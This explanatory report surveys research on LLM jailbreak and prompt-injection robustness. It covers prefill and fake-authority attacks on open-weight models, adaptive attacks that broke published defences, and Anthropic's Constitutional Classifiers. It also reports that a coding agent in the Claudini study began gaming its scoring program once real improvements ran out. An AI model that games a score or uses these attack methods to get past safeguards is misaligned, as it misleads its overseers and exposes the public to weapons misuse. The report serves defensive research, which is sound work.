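How quickly a jailbreak is patched depends on the company's willingness to patch it. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, through DeepSeek's own hosted service. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged. DeepSeek could have blocked it on its own servers. OpenAI's quick fix for GPT-5 followed a private report from testers it was working with, so it is little evidence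 of how fast the company finds jailbreaks that nobody reports.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Some researchers think most protection against misuse should come from outside the model, through measures such as monitoring and bans. Wang, Knight and colleagues distinguish the model (the trained network) from the product built on it and from the wider system, which includes monitoring, staff, users and the surrounding environment. In their view, a model that refuses every harmful request is essential only if a single response could do exceptional damage. Most harmful projects take many steps, so a monitor should judge the whole conversation or sequence of actions. If a small share of users makes most of the harmful requests, banning those users prevents most of the harm.

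Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a model that nobody could jailbreak would be easy to misuse, because it has no information about how people will use its output. A phishing email may simply ask an employee to open an attachment before a deadline. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Someone planning a biological attack would likewise ask mostly about ordinary laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be at the targets of attacks. Email scanners, for example, work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

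They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which they think a model should always refuse to produce. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the best place for a safeguard varies from case to case, and that blanket rules for or against putting it in the model are unhelpful. The phishing example supports this more moderate view, because it depends on the request being innocent in itself. Detailed instructions for making a known pathogen, by contrast, are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and a model can refuse to give them without harming many legitimate users.

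O'Gara pointed out that monitors need to be robust too, and Wang, Knight and colleagues want red teams to attack them by trying to finish a harmful task without setting off an alarm. But monitors may not have to be as reliable as refusals. A model that relies on refusals alone has to refuse nearly every time, while Greenblatt's monitors need to catch only one query in 20, provided they don't keep missing the same attackers.

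### Attackers can choose another model

None of these measures applies once an attacker can run a downloaded model on their own machines. Critics therefore object that protecting hosted models merely sends attackers to downloadable ones. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post that otherwise favours minimal controls, calls open-weight release the strongest objection to that position.

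Recent open-weight models have offered little resistance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that Struppek and colleagues made directly, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three kinds of attack that needed no expertise in machine learning:

| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Attacker's time | Attack success rate over harmful requests |
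|---|---|---|
| Reusing the public jailbreak | about 15 minutes | 100% |
| Inventing a user with special authority | about 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | about 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Every attack scored at least 98% in every subject. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were detailed as well as compliant.

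FAR.AI got almost the same result in November 2026 with a newer model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they supplied the start of its answer, using the same short text each time. Struppek and others had already tested more than 20 attacks of this type in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, published in February 2026, and found that they worked consistently against every major family of open-weight models.

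These tests measure how easily a person with no technical skill can misuse the models. They matter less for a capable attacker because, as Wang, Knight and colleagues note, a few rounds of retraining are generally enough to break an open-weight model's safeguards. Making such a model harder to jailbreak therefore helps little unless the protection also survives retraining.

### Defences that might survive a download

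One approach is to train a model so that later retraining does not easily undo its safeguards. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues simulated retraining attacks during training and rewarded the model for withstanding them. Its safeguards held in most of their tests. Later that year, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the retraining procedure, sometimes just a different random seed, could break this defence and a similar one.

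Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, at least for biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered data. These models knew much less about dangerous biology and were just as good at other subjects. They also withstood retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biological-threat text, over ten times as much as earlier defences could. They could still use dangerous information if they were given it, for example through a search tool, so filtering is a weaker protection for agents that can browse.

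Moonshot took a similar approach to hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that advanced the frontier of hacking ability.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was still very good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than those in earlier tests. Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had introduced in June. Filtering may have weakened Kimi, but nobody outside Moonshot can compare it with an unfiltered version. The result fits Greenblatt's expectation that a company can't remove hacking ability from a model that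 is good at programming.

### What protection hosted models still buy

Safeguards on hosted models matter most while those models are more capable than open-weight ones, as they have been so far. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI thinks the four-to-seven-month gap has broadly held since July. This lag gives defenders with access to the hosted models time to look for and fix weaknesses before attackers have an unguarded model of the same strength.

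A few months can make a large difference. In the July tests by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Chrome, the leading US models took full control on an average of 20, and Kimi K3 on none. The testers had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison suggests how much an attacker would gain by defeating those safeguards instead of using Kimi K3.

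The delay probably helps less in biology. Software companies can fix a flaw in weeks, but developing a vaccine or improving ventilation in buildings takes much longer. AISI's estimate also covers only hacking, and the gap in biological knowledge may differ.

Cost also gives some protection, though less than one might think. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, which at one byte each need about three terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But an attacker can rent the hardware or use a company that hosts the model. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that open-weight models are much cheaper to run than the hosted models they match. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it. That would deal with attackers who rent access to an open-weight model, but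 not with those who run one themselves.

An attacker may not need an open-weight model. When FAR.AI tested four leading hosted models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it broke two of them for under $300 each, while the other two resisted its attacks. One company's safeguards therefore protect the public only to the extent that its model can do things less protected models can't.

There is little direct evidence that attackers switch models when safeguards block them. Criminals do use less protected models. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks found two hacking chatbots for sale under the name WormGPT, one built on xAI's hosted model Grok and the other on the open-weight model Mixtral. A month later Ukraine's cyber-defence agency described malware that sent its requests to a hosted copy of Qwen, another open-weight model. But the people behind these tools may have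 chosen those models from the start because they were cheap or convenient.

The hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 chose Claude, a well-guarded hosted model, although open-weight models were available for free. Presumably Claude was enough better to justify the trouble of deceiving it and the risk of discovery. To measure how often attackers switch models, researchers would have to follow the same attackers after a ban or a new safeguard and see whether they gave up, opened another account or moved to a different model. A company can see the first two on its own service, but it usually can't track people who leave.

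## The view that robustness research is not making progress

The case for more robustness research assumes that the research can succeed, which was O'Gara's weakest premise. Some leading researchers doubt that it is succeeding. Rando and colleagues first published their critique in February 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, as *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They think the subject matters, but they worry that after a decade of work, researchers still hadn't made image classifiers robust to tiny changes, which is an artificially simple problem. The field then moved on to language models, where Rando and colleagues think the problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate.

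### Three obstacles

Unlearning, which means making a trained model lose something it has learned, is an example of a problem that has become less precisely defined. Researchers originally tried to remove the influence of a single training example, so that the model would be indistinguishable from one trained without it. That goal is precise, and exact solutions exist. With language models, researchers usually want to remove a whole subject, such as how to make biological weapons, and keep the rest of biology. Nobody can say exactly where the dangerous part ends, so it is unclear what would count as success. Work on jailbreaks has the same problem because "harmful" has no formal definition.

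The problems are harder to solve mainly because automated search for attacks works much less well on text than on images. Words can't change by tiny amounts, as pixels can, and Rando and colleagues describe the available methods as close to random search. This also makes defence harder, because the most reliable defence for images is to train on the strongest attacks a program can find. Defenders can't do the same for text unless they can generate strong attacks automatically.

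Evaluation is harder partly because a defence can filter answers with a model similar to the one used to grade them. The defence can then score almost perfectly, because the two models make the same mistakes. Companies also change their models without notice. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the automated attacks that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Some companies then updated their models to resist the attacks, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the models had become more robust or the companies had just added something like a filter.

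Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they say the worst case has barely improved, because most models still produce harmful answers under some attack.

Rando and colleagues' title claims more than they can show. Nobody can show that robustness has stood still if it can't be measured properly. Even on the simple image problem, the best accuracy under attack rose from 46% in 2017 (Mądry and colleagues) to about 70% in 2023 (O'Gara). In the paper itself, Rando and colleagues warn only that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

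### Simpler problems with checkable answers

Schwinn and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis independently and concentrated on what to do about it. They start from what researchers would need in order to know how robust a model is. Let *f* be the model, *x* an ordinary input, *C*(*x*) the set of inputs that an attacker may use instead, and *d* a measure of how much two outputs differ. Then

$$A(x)\ \le\ \max_{\tilde{x}\in C(x)} d\big(f(x),f(\tilde{x})\big)\ \le\ B(x)$$

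The middle term is the worst change that an attacker could cause, and computing it directly is usually impractical. *A*(*x*) is the largest change that researchers have produced with actual attacks, and *B*(*x*) is a limit that they have proved no allowed input can exceed. If *A* and *B* are close, researchers know how robust the model is. For small image classifiers, they could often calculate both, though the gap was wide. The proof methods don't scale well to language models, so in practice researchers have only *A*, which is too low when the attacks are weak.

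Schwinn and colleagues therefore want researchers to work on smaller problems in which success is easy to check. One test might be whether an attack can make a model use a slur, which is much easier to detect than harmful advice. A company could also release a model trained to reveal a secret key only when it receives a hidden trigger. Researchers would know that a successful input existed, so failing to find it would mean the search was weak. In an ordinary jailbreak test, a failed search could also mean that the model is robust. Schwinn and colleagues also call for public leaderboards with standard attacks, and for access to commercial models that stay unchanged for a guaranteed period.

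Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defence can pass simple tests and still fail in use. Image classifiers that resist small pixel changes may be fooled by a change of colour or weather. People have also found trivial rewordings that automated searches had missed and that worked on most leading language models. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers state whether a paper is meant to demonstrate a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. Demonstrating a danger can be valuable even if nobody can define "harmful" exactly, but work meant to advance understanding should use a problem precise enough for progress to be measurable.

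### The cycle of broken defences

The best evidence for the pessimists is a pattern that has recurred for a decade. Researchers publish a defence and report that it stops nearly all of a set of known attacks, then others design an attack for that defence and usually succeed. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 defences from leading machine-learning venues that researchers broke with such adaptive attacks. They doubted that the same would happen with language models because they thought breaking a defence would take too much time and computing for most outsiders to bother, not because they expected the defences to hold.

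Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They had four methods available, three kinds of automated search and a public contest with more than 500 participants, and for each defence they chose the one they thought most likely to work. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

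| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | Attack success rate with automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions (3 defences) | Text in the prompt reminds the model what to obey or refuse | above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks (3) | The model learns from examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Detectors (4) | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | above 90% for three, 71% for one |
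| Hidden checks (2) | The system runs a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 95% for one; the other failed in every trial |

The rates are measured over harmful requests for some defences and over attack scenarios for others, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they still contrast clearly with the original claims. Static attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, in 2% of the scenarios in a standard set of agent tasks. The adaptive search raised the attack success rate to 96%.

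People did even better than the programs. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the contestants in 100%. This comparison somewhat favors the contestants, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues think the trained defences failed because their developers trained them on a fixed set of attacks. Image classifiers gained real robustness only when researchers generated new attacks against the current model throughout training, as Mądry and colleagues did. The contest between language models in *GPT-Red* follows the same principle.

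Circuit Breakers shows why the attacker's level of access matters in a test. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. Its tests included an unusually powerful attacker, who can alter the numbers the model converts its input into. The attacker's reported success rates on harmful requests were 15.7% against one protected model and 9.6% against another. A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made three simple changes to the same attack and reached 100% against both.

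Schwinn and Geisler pointed out that this attacker is unrealistically strong for a model that a company hosts, since customers can send only text. Their result therefore discredited the original figure but did not show that the defence would fail in a product. Nasr and colleagues provided evidence of this the next year, when they also reached a 100% success rate with attacks written in ordinary text.

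A more recent example is JBShield, which monitors a model's internal activity for one signal associated with harmful content and another associated with jailbreaks. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) adapted a standard automated attack to the defence and tried five configurations on an 8-billion-parameter model. The attack succeeded on 46.2% of harmful requests on average and 53.4% at best. Against the full version of JBShield, which also tries to restore the model's refusals, the best result was 30.7%. Recalibrating the defence did not fix the weakness.

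Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement that tracks the model's internal activity at many points instead of a few. When they attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, they succeeded at most 7% of the time, using 13 times as much computing. That is a better test than most new defences get. But they designed both the defence and the attack, and other researchers have already broken detectors built on related statistics, so outsiders may succeed more often.

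Stacking several defences doesn't necessarily end the cycle of attacks and defences. FAR.AI's *STACK* (2025) describes a system with several layers of filters that conventional attacks never got through, but an attack designed to defeat those layers succeeded in 71% of catastrophic-risk scenarios.

### Whether size and computing power help

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured whether attackers or defenders gain more as models grow and both sides get more computing, which we can't tell from broken defences. It tested two families of open-weight models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). Most of the work used six tasks with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, or whether one word is longer than another. On these tasks, a wrong answer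 under attack is clearly a failure, and nobody has to judge what is harmful. In a seventh task, chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful requests. The researchers used three automated attacks of differing strength and counted only the examples a model had handled correctly before the attack.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded on almost every example against the smallest Pythia model and on fewer than 20% against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger chat models did resist harmful requests better than smaller ones, but the chat models, unlike those in the other tests, had been through safety training. Attackers, by contrast, succeeded more often the more computation they used, whatever the model.

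Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacks. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 new examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary inputs. Five rounds reduced the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute.

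The training also protected against a weaker attack that the researchers had left out of it. The protection was less reliable when they moved the attack text to a different part of the input. Larger models resisted the attack better than smaller ones after a small move, but no model resisted it reliably after a large move.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues estimated how much computing *A* an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of spam examples after the defender has spent *D* on this training. They fitted straight lines on logarithmic scales, which amounts to the relation

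$$A \approx k\,D^{\,s}$$

where *s* is the slope of the line and *k* sets its height. The slope was below 1 for every model size. If it were 0.5, for instance, doubling the defender's spending would multiply the attacker's cost by only 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.4. An attacker who also doubled her spending would then succeed more often than before. But the lines for larger models were more favourable to the defender. If that trend continued, a sufficiently large model would eventually cost more to attack than to defend.

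The slope supports the pessimists, but the trend with size supports the optimists. Extending that trend to a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about three trillion parameters, requires a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the comparison had fewer than 12 billion. The slope may not carry over to commercial chatbots either, because Howe and colleagues tested only one defence, mostly on classification tasks. They suggest that more efficient ways of generating attacks for training could shift the balance towards defenders.

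### AI agents that design attacks

Automated attacks are also improving because AI agents can now do some of the research. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and a program for scoring new ones. An agent would propose an algorithm, write the code, look at the score and try again, typically about 100 times, with little human help. The agents wrote programs that search for jailbreaks rather than writing the jailbreaks themselves.

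One target was an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best published algorithm got 47.5% of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, all withheld from the agent, past the classifier. The best algorithms from two independent runs got 75% and 80% past it. The other target was the large version of Meta SecAlign. An algorithm that the agent had developed on smaller, unrelated models succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published algorithm after automatic tuning.

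The agents had few new ideas. They improved the attacks mostly by combining and tuning published methods, and Claude did much worse when it started with only one of them. In one run it ran out of real improvements and began gaming the score, which did not make the attacks more effective on new requests. The algorithms also need access to a model's parameters, so outsiders can't run them directly on a hosted model, and the results don't show that commercial chatbots have become easier to jailbreak. Still, *Claudini* shows that adaptive testing no longer always needs a team of experts, which weakens Schwinn and colleagues' prediction that few outsiders would bother with it. The researchers propose that nobody should believe a claim of robustness unless the defence has survived this kind of automated attack.

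AI attackers may also be overtaking human ones at prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that human red-teaming may be reaching its limit, especially against Google's Gemini models, but that a more capable AI attacker could reliably make models follow planted instructions, even models that had looked robust on public benchmarks. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people were the stronger attackers. The new tests gave the attacker random harmless actions as goals, to measure whether a model obeys the right person rather than whether it recognises danger. A model that follows a harmless planted instruction might still refuse a damaging one, so the results may overstate the practical risk.

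Better automated attacks help attackers, but they also reduce one of the obstacles that Rando and colleagues describe. Defenders can use the same tools to find weaknesses before release and to generate training data. Who gains more probably depends on whether defenders can fix weaknesses as quickly as the tools find them.

### Whether a breakable defence is worth having

One reply to the pessimists is that academic defences are a poor guide to what a company can build. Many of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were research prototypes, and three of the four detectors were small classifiers of an old design. A company can spend far more on training data, larger classifiers and testing, as Anthropic and others have. But commercial defences can also fail. The adaptive search beat the fourth detector, Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time.

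The tests also gave attackers advantages that ordinary customers lack. Nasr and colleagues fed the detectors' confidence scores back to the search program, and nobody banned it after repeated failures. They did this because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how difficult that would be. But the difficulty matters a great deal to a company deciding what to deploy. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors limited but useful, because detectors stop some unsophisticated attackers.

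FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks safeguards by how much an attacker must spend to jailbreak a model reliably. By that measure, a defence that raises the cost from $300 to $300,000 is a large success even if someone eventually pays it. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on robustness for a decade, was fairly pessimistic about defence until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* (2026). However, a high cost protects the public only if every attacker has to pay it, and once a jailbreak is published, others can use it for free until the company blocks it.

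Defenders of language models can also use a second model to read a chatbot's answer and check whether it is dangerous. Defenders of image classifiers lacked this option because an image classifier produces only a label, which reveals little about whether someone has tampered with the picture. Schwinn and colleagues list this difference among the arguments against their own position and say that classifiers that check a chatbot's answers have given strong results.

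Rando and colleagues agree that layered systems have clearly helped to protect users, but object that the layers are complicated and secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to test them rigorously. They point out that in computer security, keeping researchers away from a system has led to serious breaches. This is a good argument for giving outside testers more access, but it doesn't show that the layers fail.

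### What would prove the pessimists wrong

No experiment can prove that a defence will withstand every attack. Nasr and colleagues say that the most researchers can do is try as hard as possible to break it and fail. A convincing counterexample to the view that the research is not making progress would be a defence that stays useful to ordinary users and holds up against independent attackers, including human experts and AI agents, who know how it works and have plenty of computing power. Ideally it would also hold up against new attacks a year or two later, since so many defences have looked good at first and then failed.

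*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a specific test of this for a newer kind of defence. Developers put fixed rules outside the model to limit which actions an agent may take, rather than trying to make the model recognise planted instructions. For example, an agent that summarises email might have no permission to forward files, even if an email persuades it to try. The test uses 629 attack cases and an attacker who knows the rules and adapts to them. It also measures how much useful work the agent can still do. If the attack success rate stays close to zero, the new defences are meaningfully stronger than the old ones, but if it rises as it did for the 12 earlier defences, the field is repeating its mistake. The outcome was still unknown in June 2026.

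An early study, *AutoDojo* (2026), tested ten recent defences against prompt injection with adaptive attacks and found that some provided protection, especially those that restrict the whole system instead of relying on the model's judgement. If this result holds against stronger attackers, the claim that the field is making no progress will be wrong for prompt injection. It could still be right for jailbreaks, where the harm usually lies in the text of the answer. A rule can stop an agent from forwarding files without understanding them, but blocking a dangerous answer requires a model to recognise the danger, and an attacker can try to fool that model too.

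## The view that layered safeguards work when a company invests in them

For most of his career, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI doubted that anyone would solve adversarial robustness. In July 2026 he told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he had changed his mind about one part of the problem. He now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker wants a language model to give detailed help with something harmful over many turns of conversation.

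His reason is that this attacker needs much more from the model than earlier attackers did. Fooling an image classifier only requires changing one label, and a little noise in the picture may be enough. To get help with a weapon, an attacker needs the model to understand the harmful goal and work towards it for thousands of words, without refusing or triggering a separate monitor. The attacker therefore has to make the goal clear enough for the model to help but obscure enough to avoid detection. A company can make this harder still with a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks to avoid missing harmful ones.

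Gleave doesn't extend this optimism to dual-use subjects such as cybersecurity, where an attacker's request can look like a programmer's. He also thinks defence has the advantage only "with the right technologies", which take a company about a year to develop and test. In FAR.AI's tests, two of the four leading hosted models resisted attacks much better in biology than in chemistry or explosives. Harmful and harmless uses are somewhat easier to tell apart in biology, but Gleave suspects that those companies simply never made the other subjects a top priority.

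### Training the model itself

The innermost layer is refusal training. In the simplest version, developers show the model examples of requests to accept and refuse, and people rate its answers. Some companies do little more. Others also use a second model. Anthropic uses one to generate many examples and score the answers against written principles, and OpenAI uses one to attack the model during training. Gleave says the best models are now hard to jailbreak even without outer safeguards.

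Models refuse less reliably in long conversations. Most refusal training uses short conversations because long ones are expensive to train on and the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with length. A model may therefore refuse a request at the start of a conversation and comply with it much later.

OpenAI also trains models to reason about its safety rules before they answer, a method it calls deliberative alignment. This gives the model a chance to recognise a disguised request. But a model that weighs arguments may accept a bad one, for instance that it can help with anthrax because the user claims to work for the government. Even then, the model writes its reasoning down, so a monitor can check it.

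With safe completions, another OpenAI method, the model answers the harmless part of a request instead of refusing. If asked how to build explosives, it might list licensed pyrotechnicians and give safety advice. The method depends on the model correctly judging which details are dangerous, so it can fail when an attacker hides what a detail is for.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* project, in which an attacking model and a group of defenders train against each other, is the largest published effort to make a model itself robust. OpenAI spent as much computing power on the attacker as on some of its largest post-training runs (training done after a model's initial training on text). It then used the attacker to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July 2026. *GPT-Red* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct prompt injections. An early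 version of the attacker discovered a type of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability or rise in wrongful refusals.

The 0.05% figure measures resistance to an attacker whose attacks were part of the training, so a newly trained attacker might do better. The project concerns prompt injection, so the results don't show how well GPT-5.6 Sol resists a user who wants help with a weapon.

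### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented outer layer is a pair of classifiers that Anthropic built to check a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the classifiers' training data can be generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, for example, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. Including permitted content helps stop the classifiers from blocking everything that mentions chemistry.

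A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category on the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translate and paraphrase this material and rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model invents further attacks. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless questions and trains the classifiers on all of it. When a new danger appears, its staff can edit the list and generate new data without waiting to collect real cases of misuse.

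The output classifier gives a new score after every token, so it can stop an answer halfway through. If *z*<sub>s</sub> is its raw score after token *s*, and σ is a function that converts raw scores to probabilities, the system's estimate of harm after *t* tokens is in effect

$$p_t=\max_{s\le t}\ \sigma(z_s)$$

The estimate is a running maximum because the system can't take back a decision to stop. If a harmless answer gets one high score in the middle, the user never sees the rest. Training on this maximum from the start can be unstable, because each example then corrects only the highest-scoring token. Sharma and colleagues therefore first train on every token's score and gradually shift to the maximum.

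Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes in which outsiders earn rewards for finding security flaws. About 183 people actively took part over two months. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model would give. The researchers estimated that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

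None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but no report answered more than five in the full detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant reached six by combining several jailbreaks. One report seemed to succeed completely, but Anthropic traced its apparent success to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

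In many of the best reports, participants exploited the grading by rephrasing a question until it was nearly harmless, or by getting very long answers that happened to mention many of the points on the marking scheme. The defence may therefore have worked better than its scores suggest. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold it.

Willison was disappointed that the target was a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues answer that an amateur needs reliable help with nearly every step. Based on their best participant's results, they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If partial information were useless and the steps independent, the chance of completing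 ten steps would be 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. A real attacker could retry, and partial information is often useful, so this is only an illustration. Gleave, who also tests mainly for universal jailbreaks, accepts that a single answer could do great harm if it supplied the one step an attacker was missing.

A later version mostly fixed the prototype's tendency to refuse harmless requests. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The test set included types of attack that the researchers had kept out of the training data, but none of the attacks adapted to the system's responses.

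In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public, who could adapt their attacks, to try to jailbreak a model protected by its classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the research paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal, and another used one it considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

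The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real amateur might learn that only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have updated them once someone found a weakness. Still, outsiders broke the system with a few thousand hours of effort.

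### The cheaper version of 2026

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the first version. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces that the model would reassemble, or have the model answer in coded language that looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that such tricks can also make the model's answers worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The variation worried them because it suggested that attackers could find versions that reduced the model's accuracy less.

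Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This worked better but needed more compute. Anthropic then put a classifier that needed less compute in front, which passed only suspicious conversations, about 10% of the total, to the more accurate one. Frequent false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

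In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. For each token *t* the probe calculates

$$z_t = w\cdot h_t + b,\qquad p_t=\sigma(z_t)$$

where *h*<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights that the probe learns, and *b* is a constant. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no cost. Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

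The hard part is training the probe to judge a conversation before it has finished. Suppose two conversations open with the same innocent chemistry question, and only one of them later turns to weapons. The training label describes each conversation as a whole, so ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the error at token *t* the weight

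$$\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

A token with a raw score of 3 counts about 148 times as much as a token with a score of −2. The probe receives almost no penalty for scoring the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless, but a heavy one for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

The probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to an exchange classifier, and the system gives their two scores almost equal weight. Anthropic tested each stage of development by paying red-teamers to try to get the model to answer eight questions about weapons. It counted a jailbreak as high-risk if the model answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

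| System | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, and took 27 hours to find on average. One jailbreak against the exchange classifier also got all eight answers, after 100 hours. Nobody found such a jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also reports that this system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic and adds about 1% to the cost of running a model.

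The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on a single jailbreak. If the final system were as easy to break as the two exchange classifiers in sequence, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. If it were as easy to break as the separate classifiers, that chance would still be about 12%. (Both percentages treat attempts as independent.) The three later systems together had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate. This is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps, but the questions and payments changed during the programme, and the systems protected different models.

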